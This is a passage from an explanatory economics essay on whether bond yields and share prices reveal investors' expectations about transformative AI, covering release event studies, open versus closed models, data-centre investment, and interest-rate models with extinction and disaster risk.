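By July 2026 the authors no longer emphasised pessimism. They concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that what the fall in yields means for growth depends on the economic model. When they divided the releases by Metaculus forecasts, they found that yields fell most when AI progress seemed fast, which made disappointment with the technology a less plausible explanation. Other economists had also responded to the earlier drafts with models in which yields fall even though expected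 growth rises. The new conclusion is more defensible but much less informative, because it leaves open whether investors think AI will make people richer.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning their makers keep the trained parameters secret and sell access. Anyone can download, run or modify an open-weight model. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and found that yields moved in opposite directions for the two groups.

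| | 30-year Treasury yield, change by 15 trading days after release | 30-year TIPS yield |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points | Fell by 0.07 to 0.10 points |
| Open-weight models | Rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points | Rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points |

With the two groups combined, the change was close to zero. This would remove the puzzle of falls adding up to an implausible total, but it also makes it doubtful that better AI generally lowers yields, because open and closed models use much the same technology.

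Björkegren suggests that open models let a wider range of companies invest in AI, and that many of those companies would have to borrow, which could raise interest rates. Investors might also expect the gains from open models to spread more widely. The market's reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 makes it at least plausible that investors distinguish between open and closed models. A week after DeepSeek released its open R1 model, Nvidia's market value fell by a record $589 billion in a day, apparently because investors began to doubt that AI companies needed to spend so much on chips.

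The falls around closed models are better established than the rises around open ones, whose p-values for ordinary Treasuries were between 0.04 and 0.08. Those p-values may be slightly too low, because when Björkegren tried his method on random dates, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. The difference between the two groups is more convincing, with p-values below 0.01. It persisted when he dropped individual releases, though dropping some combinations of them made it insignificant.

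He also tested explanations other than openness for the difference. It was not explained by a model's quality, its distance from the best model of the day or, among the open models, Chinese origin. Whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later also made no consistent difference, which is hard to reconcile with the central result of Andrews and Farboodi. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the split by Metaculus forecasts still appeared, but less clearly. Two careful studies of nearly the same events disagree about which kind of release lowers yields, and there are probably too few data to decide between them.

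### What spending on data centres implies

Companies' investment is also evidence of what people with money at stake expect from AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They were on course for about $755 billion in 2026 and perhaps $1,090 billion in 2027. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) asked how productive AI must become for this spending to pay off.

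They assumed that AI equipment lasts about four years, so that a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion of 2022 was just enough for replacements, the five companies owned equipment worth $620 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by x, the companies must buy enough in the first year to reach x times the old stock, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027 gives

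x = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

The spending therefore makes sense only if AI becomes about 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom. Nearly half of the total is the estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. If investment stayed at its 2026 level instead, the required multiple would be 2.4.

To reach a forecast for the whole economy, Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

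| Further jumps | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row follows fairly directly from the investment data. The paper uses 50% because it expresses the greatest uncertainty, not because any price implied it. Even the row with the highest figure works out at about 8% extra growth a year, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues had in mind.

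They estimated that investors expect long-run growth of about 7% a year by subtracting a dividend yield of about 1% from a real return of about 8% on American shares. This probably overstates growth, because many companies also return cash by buying back their own shares. If buybacks raised the total payout to 2.5%, the estimate would fall to 5.5%.

With a risk aversion of 3, this growth would raise the safe real interest rate by only about half a percentage point. The growth would come in rare, unpredictable jumps, so people would still want safe savings in case the jumps never came. If that is right, investors could already expect a very large boom without bond yields rising much.

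The argument assumes that managers are making sound investment decisions. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending may be a bubble, like the spending on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. It may also be a race in which each company builds enough capacity to serve customers that only one of them can win. They recalculated x for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and x ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. So even managers who privately expect their rivals to fail must also expect a large jump in productivity. But the spending shows only what these five companies hope to earn, not how likely they think extinction is.

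### Responding to AI and pricing it correctly

Even if yields respond to AI releases, they may not reflect the risks of AI accurately. Suppose a new model should raise a well-informed person's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2050 from 5% to 15%, but investors notice only that it may hold down wages. They save more, and long-term yields fall by 0.1 percentage points. An event study would show a clear response to AI, although nobody had priced the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky's objection applies only to extinction, so he can accept everything Andrews and Farboodi found.

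Opposite changes in investors' expectations can also cancel out, because bond yields respond in the same way to the prospect of extinction and the prospect of limitless abundance. If an AI release made investors think extinction was one percentage point more likely and abundance one point less likely, yields would not change.

The regularity of the falls counts against reading them as a sign of efficient pricing. If long-term yields usually drop by 0.1 percentage points around a release, the price of a 30-year Treasury usually rises by about 1.5%. Traders who could guess release dates a few weeks ahead would profit by buying beforehand, and their buying would move the fall in yields earlier until it no longer coincided with releases. AI progress may have repeatedly surprised investors in the same direction for three years, but they should eventually have learned to expect it. The releases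 since December 2025 provide a new test. If yields kept falling around them, investors have been slow to learn. If the falls have stopped, traders may have begun to anticipate them, or the original pattern may have been luck.

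## Whether transformative AI must raise interest rates

If good news about AI lowers bond yields, as it seems to have done around major releases, low rates don't necessarily mean that investors expect little from the technology. Chow and colleagues rely on the Ramsey rule, in which interest rates depend on how fast consumption grows for the investors who set bond prices. Their basic model assumes everyone is alike, so these investors get richer as fast as the economy does. Other economists have since built models in which they don't, and in some of those models rates fall when growth speeds up.

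### Workers who can only buy bonds

Take a worker who expects her consumption to grow by 2% a year. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, she wants neither to borrow nor to lend at a real rate of about 3%. Suppose she then comes to see a 3% chance each year that AI will halve her consumption. An extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her if that happened, so she becomes keener to save. The rate that would leave her content now solves

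1 = (1 + r) × 0.99 × (0.97/1.02 + 0.03/0.5),

which puts r at almost exactly zero. Growth in the rest of the economy doesn't enter the equation. If people like her set the price of bonds, safe rates could be close to zero during a boom.

In a 2026 model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall modestly at every maturity, even if AI spreads very fast. Maresca's explanation, quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, is that people who live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and their savings go into bonds.

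Capital owners have a reason to borrow at zero and buy shares, which would push the safe rate back up. Under the Kelly formula that Brown applied to Aschenbrenner's fund, an investor who expects shares to beat cash by 20% a year should hold five times her own wealth in them if their volatility is 20%. She should invest all her wealth without borrowing only if volatility is about 45%. So the safe rate can stay near zero only if shares become much riskier than a broad index usually is, if their owners are unusually cautious, or if lenders refuse to fund the purchases. Many workers also own shares through pension funds, so it is less realistic to assume that they can buy only bonds.

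### A race for wealth

A year earlier, Maresca had reached nearly the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that transformative AI takes over all human labour on the day it arrives and raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of this AI labour depends on how much capital it owns on that day, relative to the average:

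share = (household's capital / average capital)^λ.

If λ is zero, every household gets the same share of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

This gives people a reason to own capital beyond the income it produces. Suppose a household has $300,000 of capital, and its share of all future AI wages would be worth $1 million in today's money. With λ equal to 1, adding 1% to its capital costs $3,000 and secures another $10,000 of AI wages if AI arrives. With a 2% chance of arrival next year, that claim is worth $200, or 6.7% of the $3,000. Bonds carry no such claim, so nobody will hold them unless they pay about 6.7 percentage points more than capital earns in production.

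Maresca calculated real interest rates at the start of the race using two sets of forecasts, one based on Cotra's estimates and one on Metaculus.

| How households share AI labour | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion to capital (λ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
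| Strongly in favour of the richest (λ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

The first row is close to Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. Most of the increase comes from having a race at all, and a fiercer race adds little. The Metaculus forecast puts more probability on the next few years, so it affects the one-year rate more.

The race also gets nobody ahead, because all the households in the model start with the same wealth and save at the same rate. They begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca concedes is extreme. The incentive to race could be real, but a model that requires people to live on a fifth of output isn't a good guide to how high rates would go.

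People save more in both models, but they put the money into different assets. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy the assets that secure a share of AI labour, so bonds need extra yield to attract buyers. In the 2026 model, many people can't buy those assets and buy bonds instead. The 2025 result would also reverse if owning bonds secured AI labour just as owning capital does. Bonds would then need no extra yield, and the additional saving would lower their rates along with the return on capital. According to Blockworks, Maresca sees the two papers as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. The gap between them is 10 to 16 percentage points, so theory alone isn't enough to interpret a real rate of 3%.

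### When the rich save more

Chow and colleagues argued that a boom confined to the rich would still raise rates, because the rich have most influence on the price of bonds. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, also makes capital owners the people who set interest rates, but assumes that they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. The long-run real rate in his model is

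R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners and θ measures how much they enjoy wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. If AI triples their wealth, θW rises to 1 and the rate falls to 2%. (These numbers are only for illustration, since Caballero did not fit his model to data.)

The economy can settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. It never moves from the low level to the high one while investors price shares soberly, because installing so much capital looks worthwhile only once most of it is in place. Investors have to overestimate the returns for a while. Share prices then rise, companies build, and interest rates go up because companies all want to finance construction at the same time. If investors discover their mistake after companies have built enough, share prices fall but the data centres remain, and the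 economy settles at the high level, with higher wages and a lower interest rate. If they discover it too early, the economy returns to the low level.

Interest rates like those seen in 2026 could belong to the construction phase. Writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) says that spending on data centres is pushing rates up, but that weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. Cowen has suggested that artificial general intelligence could raise investment by 5% of American GDP or more within a fairly short time. But good news about AI need not raise investment immediately. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a company that can't undo its investments may wait to see how the technology develops, and borrow less in the meantime.

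If Caballero is right, encouraging AI news should raise yields on short bonds, which cover the construction boom, and lower forward rates for the distant future. He cites as support the fall in long-term yields around AI releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found that after the releases that moved AI forecasts earlier, inflation-protected yields fell most at short maturities, where the boom should have raised them.

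### Safer government debt

All the explanations so far treat government bonds as safe. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue instead that the US government is a risky borrower and that AI could make it safer. When the economy grows faster, the government's tax revenue rises much more than its spending. By the Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb they use, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower each year for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion, while mandatory spending, on programmes such as Social Security, falls by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect and improve the budget, so people who own Treasuries are betting on productivity.

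They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, about 4% of its market value, and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. These estimates already account for growth raising real interest rates. They also report that the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases. By their estimate, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.013 points per release to explain that fall, which is much more plausible than the changes in belief that Andrews and Farboodi derived from their own simple model.

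The modest change in beliefs depends on yields being extremely sensitive to growth. If the effect were proportional, half a point of extra growth would lower yields by 3.5 points, leaving the ten-year Treasury at about 1.6%, less than the inflation investors now expect. The post is also inconsistent. It gives the effect of 0.1 points of growth as both 0.7 and 1.01 points, and it has revenue growing 7% faster than GDP in one place but uses a figure that implies 53% in another. Its valuation depends heavily on what happens after 2055, because the government's projected balances before then, excluding interest payments, are worth minus $12.5 trillion today. Congress may also give the extra revenue away. Kung, Lustig and Paron recall that the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years.

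Credit default swaps offer a rough check. They insure bondholders against default, so they should get cheaper if AI makes the government a safer borrower. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in five-year swaps on US debt, although five-year Treasury yields fell. The swaps pay nothing if the government lets inflation erode its debts, and investors may worry about that more than about outright default. But yields also fell on TIPS, which are Treasury bonds that protect investors against inflation.

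The investment firm PIMCO takes a middle position. Its *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* attributes around half of the fall in long yields to the term premium, the extra yield investors demand for making one long loan instead of a series of short ones. A sounder budget could reduce this premium, but so could a stronger desire for safe savings, so PIMCO's estimate cannot show that the budget is responsible.

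### New things to buy

Under the Ramsey rule, people value an extra dollar less as they become richer. Nicholas Decker, in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that this assumes they will be buying more of the same things. Televisions, for example, have become much better as well as cheaper. If AI improves goods and services fast enough, a person could value a dollar in 2040 more than a dollar today, even if she is far richer by then. She would then save more, which would lower interest rates.

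Official growth figures don't settle whether transformative AI must raise interest rates. As the economist Philip Trammell explains, statisticians calculate growth in real consumption by averaging the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. A good that accounts for 20% of spending adds 0.2% to consumption when its quantity rises by 1%. This method works well only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same tastes. A drug that nobody can buy yet has no quantity or share of spending, however much people would pay for it.

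The objection is sound in principle, but new goods would have to be remarkable to offset the effect of explosive growth on interest rates. If γ equals 1, ten years of 30% annual growth would leave interest rates where 2% growth would only if new goods made an extra dollar about eleven times as valuable to someone with a given amount to spend.

A commenter under *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of Decker's post, thinks that new goods have historically slowed the decline in the value of money without reversing it. The commenter concludes that low rates are still evidence, though not proof, that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Longer life is the most promising exception, because even very rich people would want more money if it could buy another healthy century, depending on the price.

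### AI shares as insurance

Workers who fear AI may also buy shares in the companies that could replace them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this would affect share prices. The model has one typical household, which can buy listed shares, and a group of AI owners, who hold founders' stakes and other private shares that the household can't buy. Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, meaning a sudden leap in AI's productivity. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less.

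With γ equal to 4, an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption. At the same moment, dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level at listed AI companies, but only to 1.2 times at other companies. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so it will pay extra for them even if it dislikes everything AI companies do. The price-dividend ratio, a share's price divided by its yearly dividend, is a common measure of how much investors pay.

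| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

These figures leave out extinction, and including it would narrow the gap. A 1% chance doubles the value of AI shares relative to other shares, partly because AI dividends would grow so much and partly because they would arrive when times are bad.

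AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from a page and a half of instructions. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface himself and says there that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. Under that proposition, a cautious household that cannot insure itself would pay to block AI development even when the total benefits exceed the costs. Chen says this holds only if the model leaves out extinction.

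The share valuations don't depend on that proposition, but the paper's short formula overstates the ratio for AI shares. At a 1% chance of a singularity, the formula gives about 76 because it assumes the ratio is the same before and after a singularity, but the ratio would fall to between 19 and 20 after the first one. The table's figure of 26.5 comes from a longer calculation that allows for this fall, and repeating that calculation gives the same result.

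Chen's paper gives no bond prices, but the same household would also want safe bonds. Applying its preferences to a one-year bond gives a real rate of about 12.8% with no chance of a singularity and 10.4% with a 1% chance. Neither rate is realistic, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Fear of losing income to AI both lowers bond yields and raises the price of AI shares. Someone looking only at bonds could conclude that investors were ignoring AI, even though they were buying protection against it in both markets.

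### What public listings would change

Chen concludes that most of the premium on AI shares would disappear if households could buy private AI companies too. Anthropic's planned share offering would be a step in that direction. People who now buy chipmakers' shares because they can't invest in an AI laboratory could switch. On Chen's reasoning, the chipmakers would then lose some of their premium, and households would want fewer safe bonds, so yields would rise slightly. Maresca's 2025 model also suggests higher yields, because bonds would compete with another asset.

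The effect on bonds would probably be too small to detect. Even a very large share offering is tiny compared with more than $30 trillion of government debt, and investors have known for some time that AI laboratories might list. The change in chipmakers' shares would be easier to detect, but a listing also makes the laboratory's accounts public, which could move those shares for other reasons.

Listing the AI laboratories' shares wouldn't help most workers much, because they don't have the money to buy enough of them. Suppose a worker who earns $60,000 wants enough AI shares to replace the quarter of her income that she would lose in Chen's singularity. She would need shares that now pay $6,800 a year in dividends, which would rise by $15,000 in that scenario. At 26.5 times the dividend, those shares would cost her about $180,000, or three years' pay. Much of the profit may also go to AI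 companies that don't exist yet, whose shares nobody can buy. Maresca's frightened savers would therefore stay frightened and keep buying bonds even after every present-day laboratory had listed.

### Growth of 30% a year

Chow and colleagues have a strong reply because they define transformative AI as an enormous change. Raising growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the real rate in their basic calculation, while most of the opposing effects amount to a few points. This reply is decisive against the objection that AI makes government debt safer. A safer borrower pays a smaller risk premium, but the premium can't fall below zero, so if Treasury yields contain one point of compensation for default and inflation, AI can remove one point at most. New goods are also unlikely to offset growth of that size.

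Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that uncertainty doesn't change their core logic, because the interest rate still reflects expected growth once each possible future is weighted by how much people would value money in it. This answers the models in which workers fear AI only if bond buyers expect a share of the growth. Suppose the worker from the earlier example expects her own consumption to grow by 30% a year unless AI halves it. The chance of that loss would have to be 17% every year to hold the safe rate down to 3%. If she expects her consumption to grow by only 2%, a 3% chance is enough to bring the rate to zero, however fast the economy grows.

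Rates would stay low only if the people who do expect to get rich also didn't borrow much. Someone who expects her income to grow that fast has good reason to borrow and spend now. If capital owners receive 40% of all income and want to spend 50% more than they earn, they must borrow 20% of the economy's income, and workers would have to lend them a third of theirs. Workers are unlikely to lend that much at a rate near zero. An explosive but narrow boom would therefore raise rates too, unless the people who gain from it prefer accumulating wealth to spending it, as Caballero assumes, or can't borrow against what they expect to earn.

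Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect widely shared growth of 30% a year, but poor evidence about whether they expect growth of 11% that goes mainly to people who already own stocks. Even that slower boom would double the economy in under seven years. Extinction has the same effect on rates in all these models.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Who gains from AI | Who sets the price of bonds | Yields when AI news is good |
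|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rule (Chow and colleagues) | Everyone | Everyone | Rise |
| Race for wealth (Maresca, 2025) | Whoever owns most capital | Households that could buy capital instead | Rise sharply |
| Frightened workers (Maresca, 2026) | Owners of shares | Workers who can buy only bonds | Fall |
| Saving by the rich (Caballero) | Mostly capital owners, though wages rise | Capital owners | Rise during the boom, then settle lower |
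| Safer government (Kung, Lustig and Paron) | The government and its creditors | Investors worried about public debt | Fall on government bonds |
| New goods (Decker) | Everyone | Everyone | Rise less, or fall |
| Insurance (Chen) | Owners of private AI companies | Households that can't buy those companies | Fall, while AI shares gain on others |

Data on saving would distinguish several of these explanations better than yields can. If people save less while rates rise, the Ramsey rule is probably the explanation. If they save more and rates still rise, they may be competing for wealth. If they save more and rates fall, the extra saving could come from frightened workers or from the rich, and records of who is buying bonds would show which. If new goods are the reason, people should be putting off spending because they expect better things to buy, which could be checked with a survey.

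The existing evidence counts most against the idea that only the government has become safer. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on financially strong companies' bonds also fell around encouraging releases. They also found that the gap between those yields and Treasury yields didn't widen, although it should have if Treasuries alone had become safer. They warn that AI may have made the companies safer too, which would keep the gap from widening.

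Björkegren's finding that yields rose around open-weight models and fell around closed ones fits the explanation based on workers' fears better than the one based on the government's budget. Faster growth should help the budget whichever kind of model produces it. But if investors think open models spread the gains more widely, those models should frighten workers less and give them more reason to spend. That evidence is fragile, though, and Andrews and Farboodi judge that they can't tell from their own data which explanation is right either.

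## Prices when nobody is left to be paid

Economists who disagree about what an AI boom would do to interest rates mostly agree that fear of extinction would raise them. Nobody can spend money that arrives after everyone has died, so people who fear extinction want a higher return for waiting. For the same reason, this fear lowers the price of everything that pays out on a given date by the same proportion. That makes the danger very hard to detect in other prices, because comparing two such assets doesn't show how much fear there is.

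### A discount factor of zero

An asset's price is the average, across possible futures, of its payment Y times the stochastic discount factor M. M measures how much somebody wants an extra dollar in a given future, so it is high in hard times but not after human extinction, when nobody is left to want one. Andrews and Farboodi set M to zero in futures where humanity dies out, assuming that investors place no value on payments that arrive after that.

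Treating extinction as extreme poverty gives absurd results. The AI agents that wrote most of Chen's paper assumed that consumption drops to zero when humanity dies out. Someone with a risk aversion of 4 who consumes a tenth as much as before values an extra dollar 10,000 times as highly, and the figure grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. On this assumption, even the slightest risk of extinction would make a safe bond infinitely valuable. The share prices in the paper don't have this problem because the agents counted every payment after extinction as zero. Chen notes in his preface that it would be cleaner to leave consumption after extinction undefined.

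M can also approach zero when people are very rich. Andrews and Farboodi give the example of a post-scarcity economy, in which everyone can consume without limit and has no use for another dollar. In less extreme booms, M is small but above zero.

Textbook finance assumes that M is above zero in every possible future. If it weren't, some contract would cost nothing today, never require its owner to pay anything, and still have a chance of paying out. Economists call this an arbitrage, and they assume that traders would buy the contract until it was no longer free. But a contract that pays only after extinction is free, and nobody has any reason to buy it. Andrews and Farboodi therefore assume only that M is never below zero, which still rules out a negative price for a contract that can never require its owner to pay anything.

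### Why the chance of extinction cancels

Let π be the chance that M is zero on some future date. Those futures add nothing to the average, so an asset that pays Y on that date costs

price = (1 − π) × E[M × Y, given that M is above zero].

Any other asset that pays only on the same date has the same factor of 1 − π in its price, so dividing one price by the other cancels it. The ratio depends only on what traders expect in the futures where money still matters.

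Suppose a safe bond that pays $1 in ten years would cost 75 cents if there were no risk of extinction. We can compare it with two contracts, one that pays $1 in ten years if humanity is still alive and one that pays $1 then if humanity is extinct.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Safe bond | Contract on survival | Contract on extinction | Yearly yield on the bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
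| None | 75 cents | 75 cents | 0 | 2.9% |
| 20% | 60 cents | 60 cents | 0 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 37.5 cents | 37.5 cents | 0 | 10.3% |

Dividing a contract's price by the price of a safe bond normally gives a rough probability. Here it gives a 100% chance of survival in every row, whatever traders believe.

Even traders who expect extinction would help keep the prices this way. Suppose the bond costs 60 cents but the contract on survival costs only 55. A trader can borrow 60 cents by promising to repay $1 in ten years, buy the contract, and keep the remaining 5 cents. If humanity survives, the contract pays exactly what she owes. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to collect. She profits whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 99%. Likewise, anyone who sells a contract on extinction for 3 cents can spend the money and will never have to pay the dollar. On an actual exchange, fees and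 hopes of reselling could still keep the price of the extinction contract a little above zero.

Only the column in the table that compares money in ten years with money today shows the effect of the risk. The 20% risk lowers the bond's price by 20%, from 75 cents to 60, and that same loss limits how far yields can rise. Comparing bonds that mature on different dates can also help, because extinction between those dates would make only the later payment worthless. But investors can't infer the risk from the bond's price unless they know it would otherwise have been 75 cents. The bond would also cost 60 cents if nobody feared extinction but everyone expected to be much richer.

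An investor dividing her savings between two assets can ignore the futures in which neither would be any use to her. Those futures matter only when she decides how much to save. Extinction risk can therefore affect interest rates, as Chow and colleagues argue, without affecting which assets people prefer.

For abundance the cancellation is only approximate, since money keeps some of its value. Suppose traders see a 20% chance that consumption will grow by 30% a year for a decade, and otherwise expect 2%. With impatience of 1% a year and γ equal to 1, a contract that pays $1 after the boom costs 1.3 cents, while a safe bond costs 61 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives an implied probability of about 2% instead of 20%. With γ equal to 2, it is 0.2%. The price contains some information about the probability, but extracting it requires knowing how much people would value money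 after the boom.

News about extinction could still move the ratio of two prices if it also changed what traders expected to happen if humanity survived. A very capable new AI model might raise both the risk of extinction and the profits chipmakers would earn in the case of survival. Chipmakers' shares would then rise relative to other shares, but only because of the profits. The relative rise would be about the same if the model were harmless.

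### Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS

The cancellation gives researchers a way to test explanations based on extinction. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases of new AI models, which could mean that investors had come to think extinction or limitless abundance less likely. If that were the whole explanation, the prices of an ordinary Treasury and a TIPS bond that pay out on the same date should have risen by the same proportion. The ratio of their prices is

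((1 + Treasury yield) / (1 + TIPS yield))^(−h),

where h is the number of years until both bonds mature.

At yields of 5% and 3%, a promise of $1,000 in twenty years costs $377 as an ordinary bond and $554 as TIPS, a ratio of 0.68. If the chance that money will be useless by then falls from 20% to 15%, both prices rise by 6.25%, to $400 and $588, and the ratio stays at 0.68. If investors instead come to expect lower inflation, the ordinary bond gains value, but TIPS need not.

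Andrews and Farboodi measured the ratio from 30 trading days before each of the 30 releases to 30 days after. It hardly changed at short maturities but rose at long ones. The rise was marginally significant at nine years and more significant at longer maturities. Ordinary Treasuries gained on TIPS, probably because investors expected lower inflation in the distant future. A falling chance that M is zero cannot produce this pattern, so it cannot be the only reason yields fell.

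It could still be a large part of the reason. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two falls in yield. The fall common to both bonds could have come from less fear of extinction, gloomier growth forecasts, or another explanation economists have proposed. TIPS are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasuries, and a change in that difficulty would move the ratio even if expectations had not changed.

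The test also gives its weakest evidence around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected faster progress, which is where yields fell most. Around those releases, the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields did not change significantly except at the longest maturities, where it narrowed slightly. The gap narrowed more consistently around the 13 disappointing releases, so part of the evidence against an explanation based purely on extinction or abundance comes from releases around which yields themselves did not clearly move.

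### Disasters that people survive

Fear of a disaster that leaves people alive but poor has the opposite effect on safe bonds. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz used this fear to explain why shares had earned so much more than safe bonds. In his account, people accept a low return on a safe bond because it will still pay them after a collapse, when they will badly need the money.

Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, extended this theory and added a separate risk that the world ends, for example through an asteroid strike or all-out nuclear war. In the other kind of disaster, such as the Great Depression, output collapses but people keep their property.

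A 1% yearly risk of each shows the contrast. With γ equal to 3, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth 2³, or 8, times as much to her. Set M to 1 for a year without disaster. A 1% risk that consumption halves raises the average of M to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07,

so a one-year safe bond gains 7% in price. A 1% risk of extinction lowers the average to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99,

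and the bond loses 1%.

Adding both risks to the Ramsey rule gives

r ≈ ρ + γg + δ − d × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1],

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, d is the yearly risk of a survivable disaster and b is the fraction of consumption that people lose in it. (Barro's version also has a small term for the ordinary ups and downs of the economy.) The next table uses Barro's values of 2% for impatience, 2.5% for growth and 3 for γ. The returns apply for as long as the world has not ended.

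| Yearly risk | Safe real rate | Expected return on shares | Price-earnings ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 9.4% | 14.0 |
| 1% risk of extinction | 10.3% | 10.4% | 12.1 |
| 1% risk that output halves | 2.6% | 6.0% | 24.7 |
| 1% risk of each | 3.6% | 7.0% | 19.6 |

A safe rate of 9% is far above the 1.7% a year that government bills in seven large economies earned on average, after inflation, from 1954 to 2004. Barro's main point was that a small risk of a survivable disaster lowers the rate to a more believable level. In the table, the risk of extinction adds one percentage point to both returns and leaves the gap between them at 0.1 points, because shares and bonds are equally useless afterwards. The risk of a halving widens the gap to 3.4 points, because bonds keep paying in full while shares lose half their dividends. Share prices also rise under the risk of a halving,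 because people who fear a disaster save more in every form.

With these values, safe rates fall unless the risk of extinction rises more than seven times as much as the risk of a halving. If someone reads about AI and raises her estimate of the yearly risk of extinction by one percentage point, and of a disaster that halves her consumption by 0.15 points, she will accept a slightly lower safe rate, even though nearly all of the added risk is of extinction. The multiplier depends heavily on γ. It is 15 when γ is 4, but only 1 when γ is 1, in which case equal increases in the two risks cancel exactly.

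This is a serious problem for anyone who infers extinction risk from interest rates. Chow and colleagues define unaligned AI as AI that kills everyone, so their theoretical claim that it would raise rates is sound. But few people who worry about AI think extinction is the only bad outcome. Even a modest fear of lesser catastrophes, which they would hardly mention beside extinction, could completely mask the effect of their fear of extinction on rates.

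In 2005 Barro used the distinction to answer two critics of Rietz, Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott. They had objected that Rietz's theory appeared to require real interest rates to fall when nuclear war seemed more likely, and that rates had not fallen. Barro replied that they had confused the two kinds of disaster. A nuclear war might leave people poor or end the world, so fear of it could lower or raise rates.

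The published version of the theory, Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006), drops the separate risk that the world ends, so the formula in which that risk raises safe rates appears only in the 2005 working paper. The letter q, which stood for that risk in 2005, now stands for the chance that a government partly defaults on its debts during a disaster. The end of the world appears only in remarks about nuclear war. Barro writes that default would be very likely after a nuclear conflict, "especially if it led to the end of the world!", but still concludes that the effect on rates is ambiguous.

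### How extinction narrows the gap between AI and other shares

One of Chen's results seems to contradict the cancellation. In his model, workers pay extra for AI shares as insurance against a singularity that leaves them poorer. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares is 2.0 times that of other shares if nobody dies, but 1.7 times if one singularity in five kills everyone. Extinction risk should have lowered both ratios by about the same proportion, so it is not obvious why the gap narrowed.

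It narrowed because the model keeps the total chance of a singularity at 1%, so a higher chance of extinction means a lower chance of the singularity that workers want to insure against. In that singularity, they survive and lose income, but collect much larger dividends from AI companies. As it becomes less likely, they pay less for the insurance. Chen's figures make it possible to separate this effect from the effect of extinction itself.

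| Yearly chance of a singularity that people survive | Yearly chance of extinction | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.00 |
| 0.8% | None | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.72 |
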